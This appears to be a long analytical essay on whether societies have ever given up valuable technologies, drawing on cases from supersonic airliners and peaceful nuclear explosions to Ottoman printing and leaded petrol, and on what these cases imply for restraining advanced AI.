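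Researchers have not given up challenge trials in general. They have run 284 since 1980, and the number almost doubled from the 2000s to the 2010s, according to Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery*. Small challenge trials can mislead, which limits their value. *Strategic and scientific contributions of human challenge trials for vaccine development* (Abo, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2023) reviewed vaccines for 19 diseases. One influenza vaccine seemed 60 percent effective in a trial with 22 people but only 2 percent effective in a later one with 118. Uncertainty about regulators also limits the value of challenge trials. IFP, an American think tank, notes that companies can't tell how US regulators would use the data when deciding whether to approve a vaccine, which makes the data's worth hard to judge.

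### Modified crops and human clones

AI Impacts lists genetically modified (GM) crops and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer as plausible cases that it has not investigated. The European Union has approved very few GM crops for cultivation, and many member states ban growing even those. In *The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops on farm income* (2011), Park, McFarlane and colleagues estimated that EU farmers would earn €443–929 million more a year if they could grow GM maize, cotton, soya, rapeseed and sugar beet wherever these crops would help.

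This figure leaves out what seed companies and consumers might have gained, but it is well under 1 percent of the value of what European farms produce. Ordinary seeds are a close substitute. Europe also imports large amounts of GM soya to feed its livestock, so it has restricted growing these crops much more than using them. The case fits Barnett and colleagues' argument very closely.

Human cloning is different because many people who knew the field expected it. Scientists in Edinburgh cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and President Clinton then stopped federal funding for research on human cloning. Karpf's 2024 essay reviews the magazine *Wired*'s coverage of the subject from 1997 to 2002. *Wired* predicted on its February 2001 cover that someone would clone a human within 12 months. The president of Infigen, a company with a claim to a patent used in animal cloning, told the magazine that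 this had probably happened already because it was "too easy". Infigen shut down after losing a patent dispute in 2003, and there is still no human clone.

Karpf attributes this to how research works. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts. A whole team would have had to deceive its university's review board and risk its members' careers, with no assurance of success. Private investors rarely pay for research this uncertain, so once governments withdrew their money, hardly anyone was left to fund it.

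Karpf also thinks the case for cloning people was never compelling. The payoff may have been small or, as Barnett and colleagues hold, just slow to arrive. Either way, cloning is weak evidence that societies can resist large profits. It gives more reason to distrust predictions that a technology is inevitable, especially when they come from people trying to sell a patent.

### Where restraint failed

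Barnett and colleagues also describe cases where restraint failed. In the 15th and 16th centuries, Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press through licences and censorship but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. In the early 19th century, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs to Europe and the United States, where new industries grew up.

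Barnett and colleagues' most recent example is encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition to restrict it. It also pursued developers and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that let officials read encrypted messages. By their account, these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

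All three technologies were valuable, but no society in these cases tried to do without one. Britain kept using its machines and wanted to keep them from foreigners. The American government itself relied on encryption. The monarchies wanted printers to print only what the crown approved. The failures suggest that a government can't keep a valuable technology to itself for long once it exists. They are much weaker evidence that nobody could have refrained from developing it.

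In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger similarly thinks that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing the spread of something that already works, because imitators can copy the design and already know it is worth having. Innovation in an industry also tends to happen in one or a few cities, and if regulation destroys one of these clusters, it usually doesn't reappear in another country. American regulation seems to have slowed reactor research worldwide. China recently built two advanced reactors, but their designs go back to experimental ones that the United States and Germany were running in the 1960s.

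Of the three failures, encryption is the most like AI because both are software, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Heninger concedes that this makes AI harder to contain once someone has built it. He is more hopeful about controlling it before then, because developers need large numbers of chips that only a few companies can make.

Most of the pauses in Heninger's evidence lasted about 50 years. Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the Mechanize piece, had earlier argued that ordinary regulation might hold up AI research for that long, though he thought a 1,000-year pause would take something more dramatic. The two sides therefore disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Both accept that a society might delay a very valuable technology for decades, and they disagree mainly about whether it could do so indefinitely.

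Delaying a technology can matter a great deal even if it eventually arrives. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts much of the determinism in the Mechanize essay but objects that the essay ignores how the outcome is reached. He compares this to the end of British rule, which he thinks was inevitable. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died. He adds that delay has victims too, such as children who die before a technology that could have saved them arrives.

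### Who would have collected the money?

The estimates of the value resisted mostly measure social value, so they don't resolve AI Impacts' main doubt about its cases, which is who could have captured that value. Heninger estimated what different actors might gain from geoengineering. A large country could expect a net benefit of around $10 billion a year, at most 1 percent of the global benefit. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less. The largest oil companies make annual profits of $10–25 billion, and geoengineering might protect their market from other climate policies. But they have spent at most a few billion dollars a year on green investments, and a backlash could drive away customers. Heninger considers their potential gain marginal.

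The $16 billion a year from replacing American coal power would go to utilities and their customers. If we value each of the 20,000 lives at $10 million, roughly in line with what US agencies use, they add $200 billion a year, and the avoided climate damage adds another $30 billion. On these assumptions, only about 7 percent of the total benefit would appear in anyone's financial accounts.

Vaccine makers had little to gain from speed. AI Impacts points out that demand for covid vaccines was not changing quickly, so it is unclear that a company would have earned more by starting two months earlier, but a volunteer's death could have badly damaged its reputation. Seed companies and farmers could have kept much of the benefit of GM crops, but that benefit was smaller.

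No one in these cases clearly turned down a trillion dollars that they could have kept. The cases therefore don't refute the thesis of Barnett and colleagues, but largely because none of them tests it severely. None of the technologies that societies held back offered its adopters a quick and overwhelming advantage.

Governments are a partial exception because they are supposed to care about benefits that no company can charge for, and they often pay for them, as when they subsidise solar panels. Yet Germany's government gave up billions of dollars a year and accepted about a thousand deaths a year by phasing out nuclear power, although it could have kept the benefits for its own citizens. That was a real sacrifice, though tiny compared with the benefits people expect from AI.

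Nuclear power in the United States may soon show how well restraint holds when rich companies stand to benefit from a technology. Technology firms have become major backers of a nuclear revival because they want electricity for their data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). The firms would keep much of the benefit, while the towns that host the plants would see little direct economic gain. The Carnegie Endowment warns that public opposition could obstruct the plans if these towns have to carry all the risks. Local protests stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, but its backers did not include some of the richest companies in the world.

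## Did forgone technologies look worthless when they were given up?

Most technologies that people abandoned decades ago look unimportant today because they have no customers and no industry behind them. They may have been worth little when people abandoned them, or they may be worth little now because the money and engineers went to their rivals, as may have happened with nuclear reactors. The argument that AI's economic value makes it harder to forgo than these technologies works only if they were already worth little when people gave them up.

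American patent law offers some evidence that restraint can reduce a technology's value. The government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret for national security. According to Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development*, these orders seem to have reduced follow-up invention and commercial use, even after the government lifted them.

The economist Matt Clancy describes a similar process that can happen without government. A few technologies get an early lead, often by chance, and their success leads to more success. He thinks this process has limits because inventors can probably discover the same basic regularities of nature by many routes. Some technologies, perhaps including human cloning, had little appeal to begin with.

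### Abandoned projects and hindsight

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has listed about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology, though he says many need much more analysis. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives examples. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States gave up on Project Westford, a scheme to secure its radio communications with half a billion copper needles in orbit. In England, people neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them, so low value is a poor explanation for that case.

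Maas warns that hindsight misleads in two ways. People remember dangerous new weapons and the failures of arms control but mostly forget projects that nobody built, so we probably underestimate how often restraint happens. And when a state drops a technology because of its risks or on moral grounds, later observers tend to assume that it was never viable and that the state would have raced to build it if it had been. *Technologies in Decline*, a collection of academic studies, describes a related "innovation bias" among scholars, who study the rise of technologies and neglect their fall.

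Someone looking for restraint can make the opposite mistake and count technologies that failed for ordinary reasons. Maas suggests that electric cars, which were as popular as petrol cars in America in the 1900s, lost out because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel finds this deeply implausible. He argues that batteries could not match the combustion engine until very recently, and the energy they store per unit of weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Culture may still have played some part, because more buyers would have meant more money for battery research. But batteries were so far behind that his objection is persuasive for electric cars, and it probably applies to other entries on the list.

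Maas concedes much of this in his Verfassungsblog essay. Some projects ended because people thought they would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something else, and others ended because of political infighting. He finds genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". The figure of 160 therefore doesn't measure how often societies gave up something valuable. To find that out, we need to know what people expected of each technology before they dropped it and, ideally, what happened to anyone who carried on.

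### Supersonic airliners

In the 1960s the US government paid for most of the work on an airliner that would fly at almost three times the speed of sound. *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, a chapter of a 1980 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, traces how forecasts of its market grew. The first were for 25 to 125 aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the programme and whose leaders publicly championed it, then commissioned studies that raised the figure to 500 and eventually to more than 800. Two other studies sponsored by the FAA had found no direct economic justification for the programme, but it went ahead.

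By 1971 airlines had reserved 122 aircraft, but the government would have recovered its investment only with the 300th delivery. Boeing, the airframe contractor, had concluded from public reaction to sonic boom tests that the aircraft could fly supersonically only over water. This ruled out about a third of the trips behind the original market estimates. Many people also feared, on preliminary evidence, that its exhaust would damage the ozone layer. By 1980 research had shown these fears to be exaggerated.

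Congress stopped funding the aircraft in 1971, after eight years and about $1 billion. The vote was 217 to 203 in the House and 51 to 46 in the Senate. Nearly half the members who voted wanted to continue, so the aircraft did not look worthless to everyone at the time.

We can judge what the United States gave up because Britain and France carried on with Concorde. Over time, its backers forecast sales of between 100 and 500 planes. They built 14 for sale and sold nine, all to the two countries' state-owned airlines, which got the other five for free. Development cost $3.25 billion, more than twelve times the highest early estimate.

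Restraint may have caused part of this failure, since the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973. In 1967 British and French industry officials had forecast a market for 350 Concordes by 1980 but warned that such limits could cut sales by as much as 40 percent, according to Aviation Week's *Concorde Prototypes In Production (1967)* (2015). On those figures, sales with the limits would have been at least

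350 × (1 − 0.4) = 210 aircraft.

The manufacturers built 336 fewer Concordes than they had forecast, and the limits account for at most 140 of those, or about 42 percent. The officials may have underestimated the effect of the limits. But the plane also faced a steep rise in fuel prices after 1973 and competition from the Boeing 747, which carried far more people at a much lower cost per seat. Concorde probably would have sold badly even without the ban.

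Forecasts remained optimistic after Concorde failed. *Prospects for Future Long-Range Aircraft*, another chapter of the 1980 study, predicted 300 to 500 advanced supersonic airliners by 2010, even if they could fly supersonically only over water. Nobody built any. Estimates made before a decision avoid hindsight, but they often come from people who want to build the technology.

The US ban on supersonic flight over land may soon end. In June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing it with a noise standard (Maharishi, 2026, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*), and an executive order directs the agency to finalise its noise standards by mid-2027 (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*). If airlines then buy supersonic aircraft in large numbers, the ban may have prevented more economic value than Concorde's sales suggest, although those purchases could also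 partly reflect half a century of improvements in design.

### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission announced Project Plowshare, a programme to find civilian uses for nuclear explosions. According to the Nevada National Security Site (2023), early plans included building two harbours and a canal in Alaska, creating artificial aquifers, and extracting oil from tar sands. The physicist Edward Teller told Alaskans, "If your mountain is not in the right place, just drop us a card." The programme set off 35 explosives in 27 tests between 1961 and 1973 (Pell, 2023, *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?*).

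The digging projects ran into opposition and a treaty. Inupiat villagers about 48 kilometres from one of the proposed harbours organised against it, and the commission never built it. In 1963 the United States signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions that spread radioactive debris across borders. Congress then authorised $17.5 million to study a new canal between the Atlantic and the Pacific, which might have forced up to 30,000 people to leave their homes. In 1970 the study commission advised the government not to count on nuclear explosives to dig the canal.

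Natural gas looked more promising. A 1967 report suggested that nuclear blasts could crack dense rock and release enough gas to add at least 18 years to the national supply. In the first test, later that year, gas production rose to six to eight times its earlier rate, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program*. But the gas contained radioactive tritium, and the company that owned the drilling rights never managed to sell it. The Atomic Energy Commission blocked sales after the second test, and its successor blocked them after the third.

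These decisions do not fully explain the project's commercial failure. By 1974 the gas programme had cost about $82 million. The Nevada National Security Site cites an estimate that 25 years of production, with all the recoverable gas, would have earned back only 15 to 40 percent of that. The comparison somewhat understates the technology's commercial potential because experiments cost more than routine operations. Still, the companies had lost interest by the time the project ended in 1977 (the Nevada site says 1975).

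Livermore, the laboratory that led the work, attributes Plowshare's end to proliferation barriers, fading industrial interest and public anxiety, "despite the program's successes". Pell describes repeated failures to prove any of the programme's aims. Whether Plowshare is a case of restraint or of failure therefore depends on which account one believes. Pell's is more convincing for gas, where the tests gave companies a fair idea of what they would get. For canals and harbours, the treaty and public opposition intervened before anyone had learned what the method was worth. The Soviet Union carried on until 1988 and set off more than 100 peaceful nuclear explosions, but they did not lead to a lasting industry either.

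In both cases, the later judgment that the technology had little value seems mostly right, so despite Maas's worry about hindsight, neither is a good example of a great sacrifice. Yet the decision-makers could not be sure of this at the time. Members of Congress who had heard forecasts of more than 800 airliners voted to stop anyway, which suggests that legislators sometimes give up a technology even when they are promised a large payoff.

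### Restraint before there was a product

Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, turned out to be very valuable. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments, including ones that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into detailed guidelines, which still prohibited a few kinds of experiment.

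The biotechnology company Genentech opened in the same year. In 1978 its scientists and their academic partners made human insulin in bacteria, and the insulin went on sale in the early 1980s. The government relaxed the guidelines in several steps, starting in 1979. Congress had considered bills to impose binding rules on companies as well as universities, but it passed none.

Researchers had found that the weakened laboratory bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory, and years of experiments had produced none of the feared disasters. This evidence would have justified looser rules even without a new industry, but the two arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to loosening them.

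The technique's commercial value was also visible at the start. Stanford University applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the moratorium, and both named inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed Berg's letter. Boyer later co-founded Genentech. The moratorium was easier to accept because it was short, covered only some experiments, and did not take a product away from anyone.

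### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem now named after him. Early in a technology's life, society could easily change its course, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say how. By the time the effects are clear, companies have invested in the technology, people have arranged their lives around it, and changing course has become slow and expensive. Sandberg infers that people with a stake in a technology rarely know about it when they could influence it most.

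Acting early risks stopping a technology for a bad reason, as the exaggerated fears about supersonic aircraft and the ozone layer show, but waiting means confronting an industry and its customers. The scientists who called for the recombinant DNA moratorium partly avoided this dilemma by pausing briefly and then adjusting the rules as they learned more.

The dilemma also offers another explanation for why restrained technologies tend to look low in value. If restraint is easiest before anyone has earned much from a technology, most successes will involve technologies whose value was still unproven, even if the eventual payoff had no influence on the decision. The pattern is then partly a matter of timing, and is weaker evidence than it seems about whether people can restrain a technology that will later be worth a great deal. Restraining one that is already profitable would still be harder.

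### How far along is AI?

Forecasts for supersonic aircraft were far too high, but Todd (2026) found that most groups underestimated recent AI progress, although some people suspect that AI forecasts are too high as well. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and their six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months.

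Some of the forecasts were far off. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Most forecasters also did not expect AI to have an 80 percent chance of completing tasks that take people three hours until the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. The leading companies' revenue also exceeded the forecasts.

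Todd includes his own forecasts and admits that he, too, expected AI's abilities to improve more slowly than they did. Many of the forecasts he scores concern test results, which are an imperfect guide to economic value. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Today's models are well past the early stage when, on Collingridge's account, a technology is easy to control, because people already use them and pay for them. Models that nobody has trained yet are closer to that stage, which is one reason a pause might be easier than withdrawing existing products. But unlike the pioneers of recombinant DNA, the developers of these models already have customers, and their current products help pay for the next ones.

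Maas notes that technologies held back in the past often needed long and uncertain development before there was anything profitable to sell, or were controlled by a single institution. The American supersonic airliner had both features, and Congress could end the programme by refusing one year's funding. AI developers can sell each generation of models while they work on the next, and no single legislature funds them all.

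When progress is surprisingly fast, people also have less time to act between learning what a technology does and finding it hard to control. In 2025 Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 97 percent in 2030 on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. By September 2026 AI had scored 94 percent. A government that timed its safety rules to his forecast would have been more than three years late.

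## Has any society forgone a general-purpose technology?

Poison gas, supersonic airliners and vaccine challenge trials each had a single use. Many people expect AI to do nearly every job, which would make it a general-purpose technology like electricity and the steam engine. Economists use this term for technologies that people use across most of the economy, that keep improving and that prompt further inventions. A society that had forgone such a technology without suffering badly would be a strong counterexample to Barnett and colleagues' argument from AI's generality.

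### How general-purpose technologies grow

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a general-purpose technology in the 1990s. They gave three criteria: many industries use the technology, it keeps improving over a long period, and it makes it easier for those industries to invent new products and methods of their own.

In their theory, some inventors improve the core technology and others find uses for it. When the core improves, uses that were too expensive or clumsy become worth developing. New uses bring in customers, which gives the makers of the core more reason to improve it. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey) describes how this worked for electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one central shaft drove all the machines, and those that needed the most power had to stand closest to it.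 Once each machine had its own electric motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which helped make Ford's assembly line possible. Electricity also led to refrigerators, washing machines and eventually computers, which all added to the demand for electricity.

Suppose each point of improvement in the core leads users to improve their applications by 0.5 points, and each point of improvement in the applications leads the makers to improve the core by 0.6 points. An initial gain of 10 points in the core adds 5 points to the applications, which add 3 points to the core, and so on. In the end the core gains

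10 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 14.3 points.

A government that blocked the applications would limit the core technology to 10 points, even without restricting the core itself. Inventors of the core and inventors of its applications each receive only part of the benefit of their work, because some of it goes to the other group. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that companies would invest too little in both. A general-purpose technology is therefore probably worth more to society than the profits it earns.

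General-purpose technologies also start out crude. According to Bekar and colleagues, the electronic computer clearly became one between 1950 and 1990, but nobody can say exactly when. Anyone who gave up computers in 1950 would have thought they were giving up only a calculating machine.

### Does AI qualify?

In their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar listed 24 general-purpose technologies. The list runs from the domestication of plants through writing, iron, printing, railways and electricity to the internet and nanotechnology. AI is not on it. In a review of the same title, Mokyr (2006) asked why the list included ships but not the screw, which goes into almost every machine.

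Italy has given up nuclear energy, which the economist Vernon Ruttan counted in 2006 among six general-purpose technologies that American military spending had helped to develop. But nuclear energy fits the definition poorly, because reactors are mainly used to make electricity, which can also be made in other ways.

*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) tests generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, against essentially the same three criteria and finds "suggestive evidence" that it qualifies. The evidence is clearest for continual improvement. In 2007 a $349 graphics chip could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and in 2024 a $299 chip could do 15.1 trillion, so the price of a trillion calculations a second fell from about $1,160 to about $20. AI has also led to further inventions, such as agents that write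 and test software and systems that let a model control a robot.

AI is widely used, but not yet heavily. Half of American workers had used it at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it every day. A representative Census Bureau survey in March 2026 found that about 17 percent of American firms used AI, compared with 88 percent in a McKinsey survey dominated by large corporations.

Baily and colleagues think generative AI may also make research more productive, as the microscope did. Giving it up would then mean losing some inventions that nobody has thought of yet. But they are unsure how soon the gains will arrive. In computing, the surge in productivity came about fifty years after the basic advances of the 1940s. An OECD study, *Is generative AI a general purpose technology*, concludes that generative AI has considerable potential to qualify as a general-purpose technology.

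Bekar and colleagues use a stricter test with six features, including the lack of any close substitute. They imagine a modern economy without electricity, where semaphore and fast mail could crudely replace the telephone but nothing could replace the internet. AI does not yet pass this test as clearly, because only a few years ago people themselves did most of what today's models do. It looks like a general-purpose technology at an early stage, as electricity was when it mainly replaced gas lamps.

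### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

The Ottoman Empire came closer than most societies to forgoing a technology on the list. Gutenberg introduced his printing press in Germany in about 1450, and by 1480 western Europe had more than 110 presses. The sultan did not authorise a press to print Ottoman Turkish in Arabic script until 1726, and its first book came out in 1729.

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, argue that the sultans were protecting their income. Religious scholars taught people that the sultan had a right to rule and to collect taxes, and their authority depended on passing on knowledge in person. Cheap books would have weakened them. Suppose the economy produces a surplus of 100, and the sultan collects 20 percent of it. Printing raises the surplus to 130, but without the scholars' full support he can collect only 15 percent:

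- without printing, 0.20 × 100 = 20
- with printing, 0.15 × 130 = 19.5.

Society would gain 30 from the presses, but the sultan would lose 0.5, so he keeps them out.

This theory also explains why the Ottomans adopted firearms within a few decades of encountering them. Guns helped the sultan's soldiers win territory and collect taxes. European kings had less to fear from printing because they relied less on the Church for their legitimacy. By the 18th century the Ottoman religious establishment had lost much of its reputation through corruption and favouritism, and the sultan was relying more on provincial notables, whose influence did not depend on controlling books.

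Historians doubt that the Ottomans ever formally banned printing. The usual story is that Sultan Bayezid II banned it in 1485 and that his son renewed the ban in 1515 on pain of death. A writer named Mystakidis mentioned such an edict in 1911. Five years later another scholar objected that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, and nobody has found it since. Coşgel and colleagues accept that the edict is doubtful but think some severe restriction was in force, partly because the 1726 permission to print describes printing as having been hidden. In a later paper, they also treat the lack of printed books as a sign of a ban. That is weaker evidence, because low demand could also explain the lack of books.

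Whatever the exact rule was, it applied only to printing in Arabic script within the Ottoman Empire. Jewish immigrants set up a Hebrew press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians followed in the 1560s. Presses in Italy and Paris printed in Arabic, and in 1588 the sultan allowed two Italian merchants to import books. The restriction was easy to enforce because an official could recognise the script without reading the text.

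Coşgel and colleagues do not estimate how much the empire lost by restricting printing. The authorised presses printed only 33 books in the rest of the 18th century, which suggests that the restriction had not been keeping many books from being printed. Historians put literacy in the empire at around 2 or 3 percent as late as 1800, compared with 10 to 30 percent in western Europe in the 16th century. But the sultan had licensed only selected printers and barred them until 1802 from printing on religious subjects, which were probably the most popular. Literacy may also have been low partly because books were scarce. When the industry did grow, six new presses produced 278 books in the decade after 1831. The empire probably lost a good deal, mainly because books and literacy had less chance to spur each other's growth.

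### Railways and industry in Austria and Russia

In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson wrote that the rulers of Austria-Hungary and Russia blocked railways and industry. Emperor Francis I of Austria is supposed to have refused a proposed northern railway "lest the revolution might come into the country". In their theory, the rulers most likely to block new technology have a fairly firm hold on power but still fear losing it. More secure rulers have little to fear from new technology, and rulers who face strong competition need to keep up.

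Other economists, including Angus Deaton and Vladimir Shchukin, have repeated the story about Francis. Vélez Álvarez (2019), in *On a historical inaccuracy by Acemoglu and Robinson*, objects that Austria had a steam railway company by 1837 and thousands of kilometres of track by the end of the century. But he confuses Francis, who died in 1835, with Franz Joseph, who reigned from 1848 to 1916. The founding of the company two years after Francis's death is consistent with his having blocked railways, but it also shows that he did not delay them for long, since the first line between two large English cities had opened only in 1830.

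Russia delayed industrialisation for longer. *Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2011) applies its theory of printing to this delay. Many of the tsars' senior officials were nobles who lived off the labour of serfs. Industry threatened the nobles' position, so the tsar would have lost their support by promoting it. After the Crimean War of 1853–56, landowners lost influence in the bureaucracy, and in the 1880s and 1890s the government promoted industry.

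"Blocked" is too strong a word for railways even before then. Shchukin also counts Nicholas I among the rulers who restrained them, but Nicholas had the state build a line from St Petersburg to Moscow, which opened in 1851. By 1917 Russia had more than 80,000 kilometres of track.

Russian industrial output grew by 5 to 6 percent a year between 1885 and 1900, according to the historian David Landes, whom Vélez Álvarez quotes. If growth at 5.5 percent could have begun twenty years earlier, output in 1900 would have been

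1.055^20 ≈ 2.9 times

as high. The real loss was probably smaller, since Russia freed its serfs only in 1861 and earlier growth would have had fewer workers and foreign methods to draw on. Coşgel and colleagues also build a second cost into their model, which is that a ruler with backward technology is more likely to lose power to a foreign attacker.

None of these states gave up the technology permanently, and their neighbours went ahead with it anyway. The rulers seem to have acted to protect their own power, as Japan's did when they let guns decline, rather than to protect the public from an accident. The cases are therefore limited evidence about restraint for safety, but they do show that a state can hold back a very valuable technology for a long time when its rulers expect to lose by it.

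### Do 24 failures make the next one likely?

Nobody managed to keep any of the 24 technologies out of the world permanently. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning a record like this into a probability. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For a 25th general-purpose technology, the chance that the world forgoes it would be

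(0 + 1)/(24 + 2) = 1/26, or about 4 percent.

The rule starts by treating every underlying rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It then weights each rate by how well it fits the record, which here is (1 − p)^24, and takes the average:

∫p(1 − p)^24 dp / ∫(1 − p)^24 dp = (1/650) / (1/25) = 1/26.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 24 cases are not proper trials, because a technology gets onto the list only if people use it widely. Bekar and colleagues leave out hydrogen fuel cells, for example, because the cells never became efficient enough to spread. Any technology that the whole world had given up would also be missing, so the selection rule guaranteed the result of 0 out of 24.

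The bigger problem is that hardly anyone tried to forgo these technologies. The closest case on the list is biotechnology, where scientists paused some experiments in 1974 out of concern for safety, but they meant to resume and did. If nobody seriously tried to forgo any of the 24 for safety, there are no relevant trials, and Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or one half. That is not a forecast, because the rule gives one half whenever there is no evidence.

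It helps to separate two questions:

chance that the world forgoes AI = chance of a serious attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds.

If the chance of a serious attempt to forgo AI were 8 percent and the chance of it succeeding were one half, the chance of forgoing AI would be 4 percent, almost the same as 1/26. So 1/26 could be a reasonable guess at the chance that people will forgo AI, but we couldn't tell from it whether a serious attempt would work.

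The lack of attempts is itself some evidence that technologies this useful are hard to give up. Electricity started fires and killed people, and societies responded with wiring rules rather than abolition. But few of the 24 technologies seemed likely to cause a catastrophe on the scale that some people fear from AI, so earlier societies had much less reason to try to give them up.

### Banning the harm and keeping the technology

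No country has given up the car or the internal combustion engine, which are both on the list, but every country has stopped selling leaded petrol for cars. In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound prevented knocking, in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment and can damage the engine. Companies began selling petrol containing the compound in 1923. Ethanol also prevented knocking, but only in much larger amounts, and the lead compound was easier to patent.

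Several workers who made the lead additive for petrol died of lead poisoning in 1924. Its makers suspended sales the next year but resumed them in 1926, after a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. From the 1970s governments began to reduce the lead in petrol, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that clean exhaust and partly because of evidence that it harmed children's brains. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021.

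Drivers could give up leaded petrol and keep their cars because refiners had other ways to prevent knocking. Lead added little value over these alternatives, but the companies that sold it captured a lot of value, which helps to explain why giving it up took 98 years. Inspectors could also test petrol for lead, much as Ottoman officials could recognise an alphabet. A dangerous ability in an AI model may be harder to detect and to separate from useful abilities.

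### Which technology would a society be forgoing?

Bekar and colleagues define a general-purpose technology as an evolving body of knowledge rather than a single machine. By that definition, the counterpart of electricity or computing is AI as a whole, including spam filters and software that reads medical scans. Societies already use AI in this broad sense widely, and it would be extremely hard to give up.

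But the bill that Sanders and Casar proposed would ban only artificial superintelligence, which does not exist yet. A closer comparison is with the most advanced forms of general-purpose technologies, some of which societies have forgone. Airlines have not flown supersonic airliners since Concorde retired in 2003, though they still fly slower planes. Nobody has cloned a human being, even though biologists routinely use genetic engineering.

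These parallels are also imperfect. Few people would have paid for human cloning, and a supersonic airliner did the same job as an ordinary one in less time, whereas superintelligence might be useful for more tasks than the AI it grew out of. The history of computing is also discouraging, since no society chose to keep the computers it had and forgo faster ones.

A limit on the most advanced AI would slow or stop improvement of the core technology, one of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's three criteria for a general-purpose technology. Companies could still invent new uses for the models they had. Many might be left to invent, since factory owners took decades to work out how to use the electric motor.

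## Is AI seen as too useful in war to limit?

A government willing to accept slower economic growth for safety might still refuse to limit AI for fear of losing a war. States have limited useful weapons before, but people who think AI is different usually make three claims without separating them. They claim that AI improves many military tasks, that leadership in AI could give one state a decisive advantage, large enough to impose its will on its rivals, and that national leaders believe in such an advantage, whether or not it exists. There is good evidence that AI is useful in war, but much weaker evidence that it is decisive.

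### Useful, but decisive?

Early in the US-Israeli war against Iran in 2026, the Pentagon said it had struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. It analysed incoming data with Palantir's targeting system, Maven, and Anthropic's Claude. Maven already had more than 20,000 users in 35 military organisations by May 2025. The historian Niall Ferguson quotes press reports of all this but thinks they almost certainly exaggerate AI's contribution.

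Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, also points to AI's limits. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, mostly with threats and a few mines and drone strikes, and AI gave the United States no good way to respond. By helping to hit so many targets so quickly, AI also helped use up munitions that will take many months to replace.

The Pentagon is nevertheless reorganising itself around the technology. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots through all the armed forces. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new command needs legislation,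 but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

Hegseth's reasons support the claim that AI is useful better than the claim that it is decisive. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he said the lesson of Ukraine was that armies need a system for adapting quickly, not that one type of drone wins wars. He named the planning team Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbows helped defeat a larger French army, though Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

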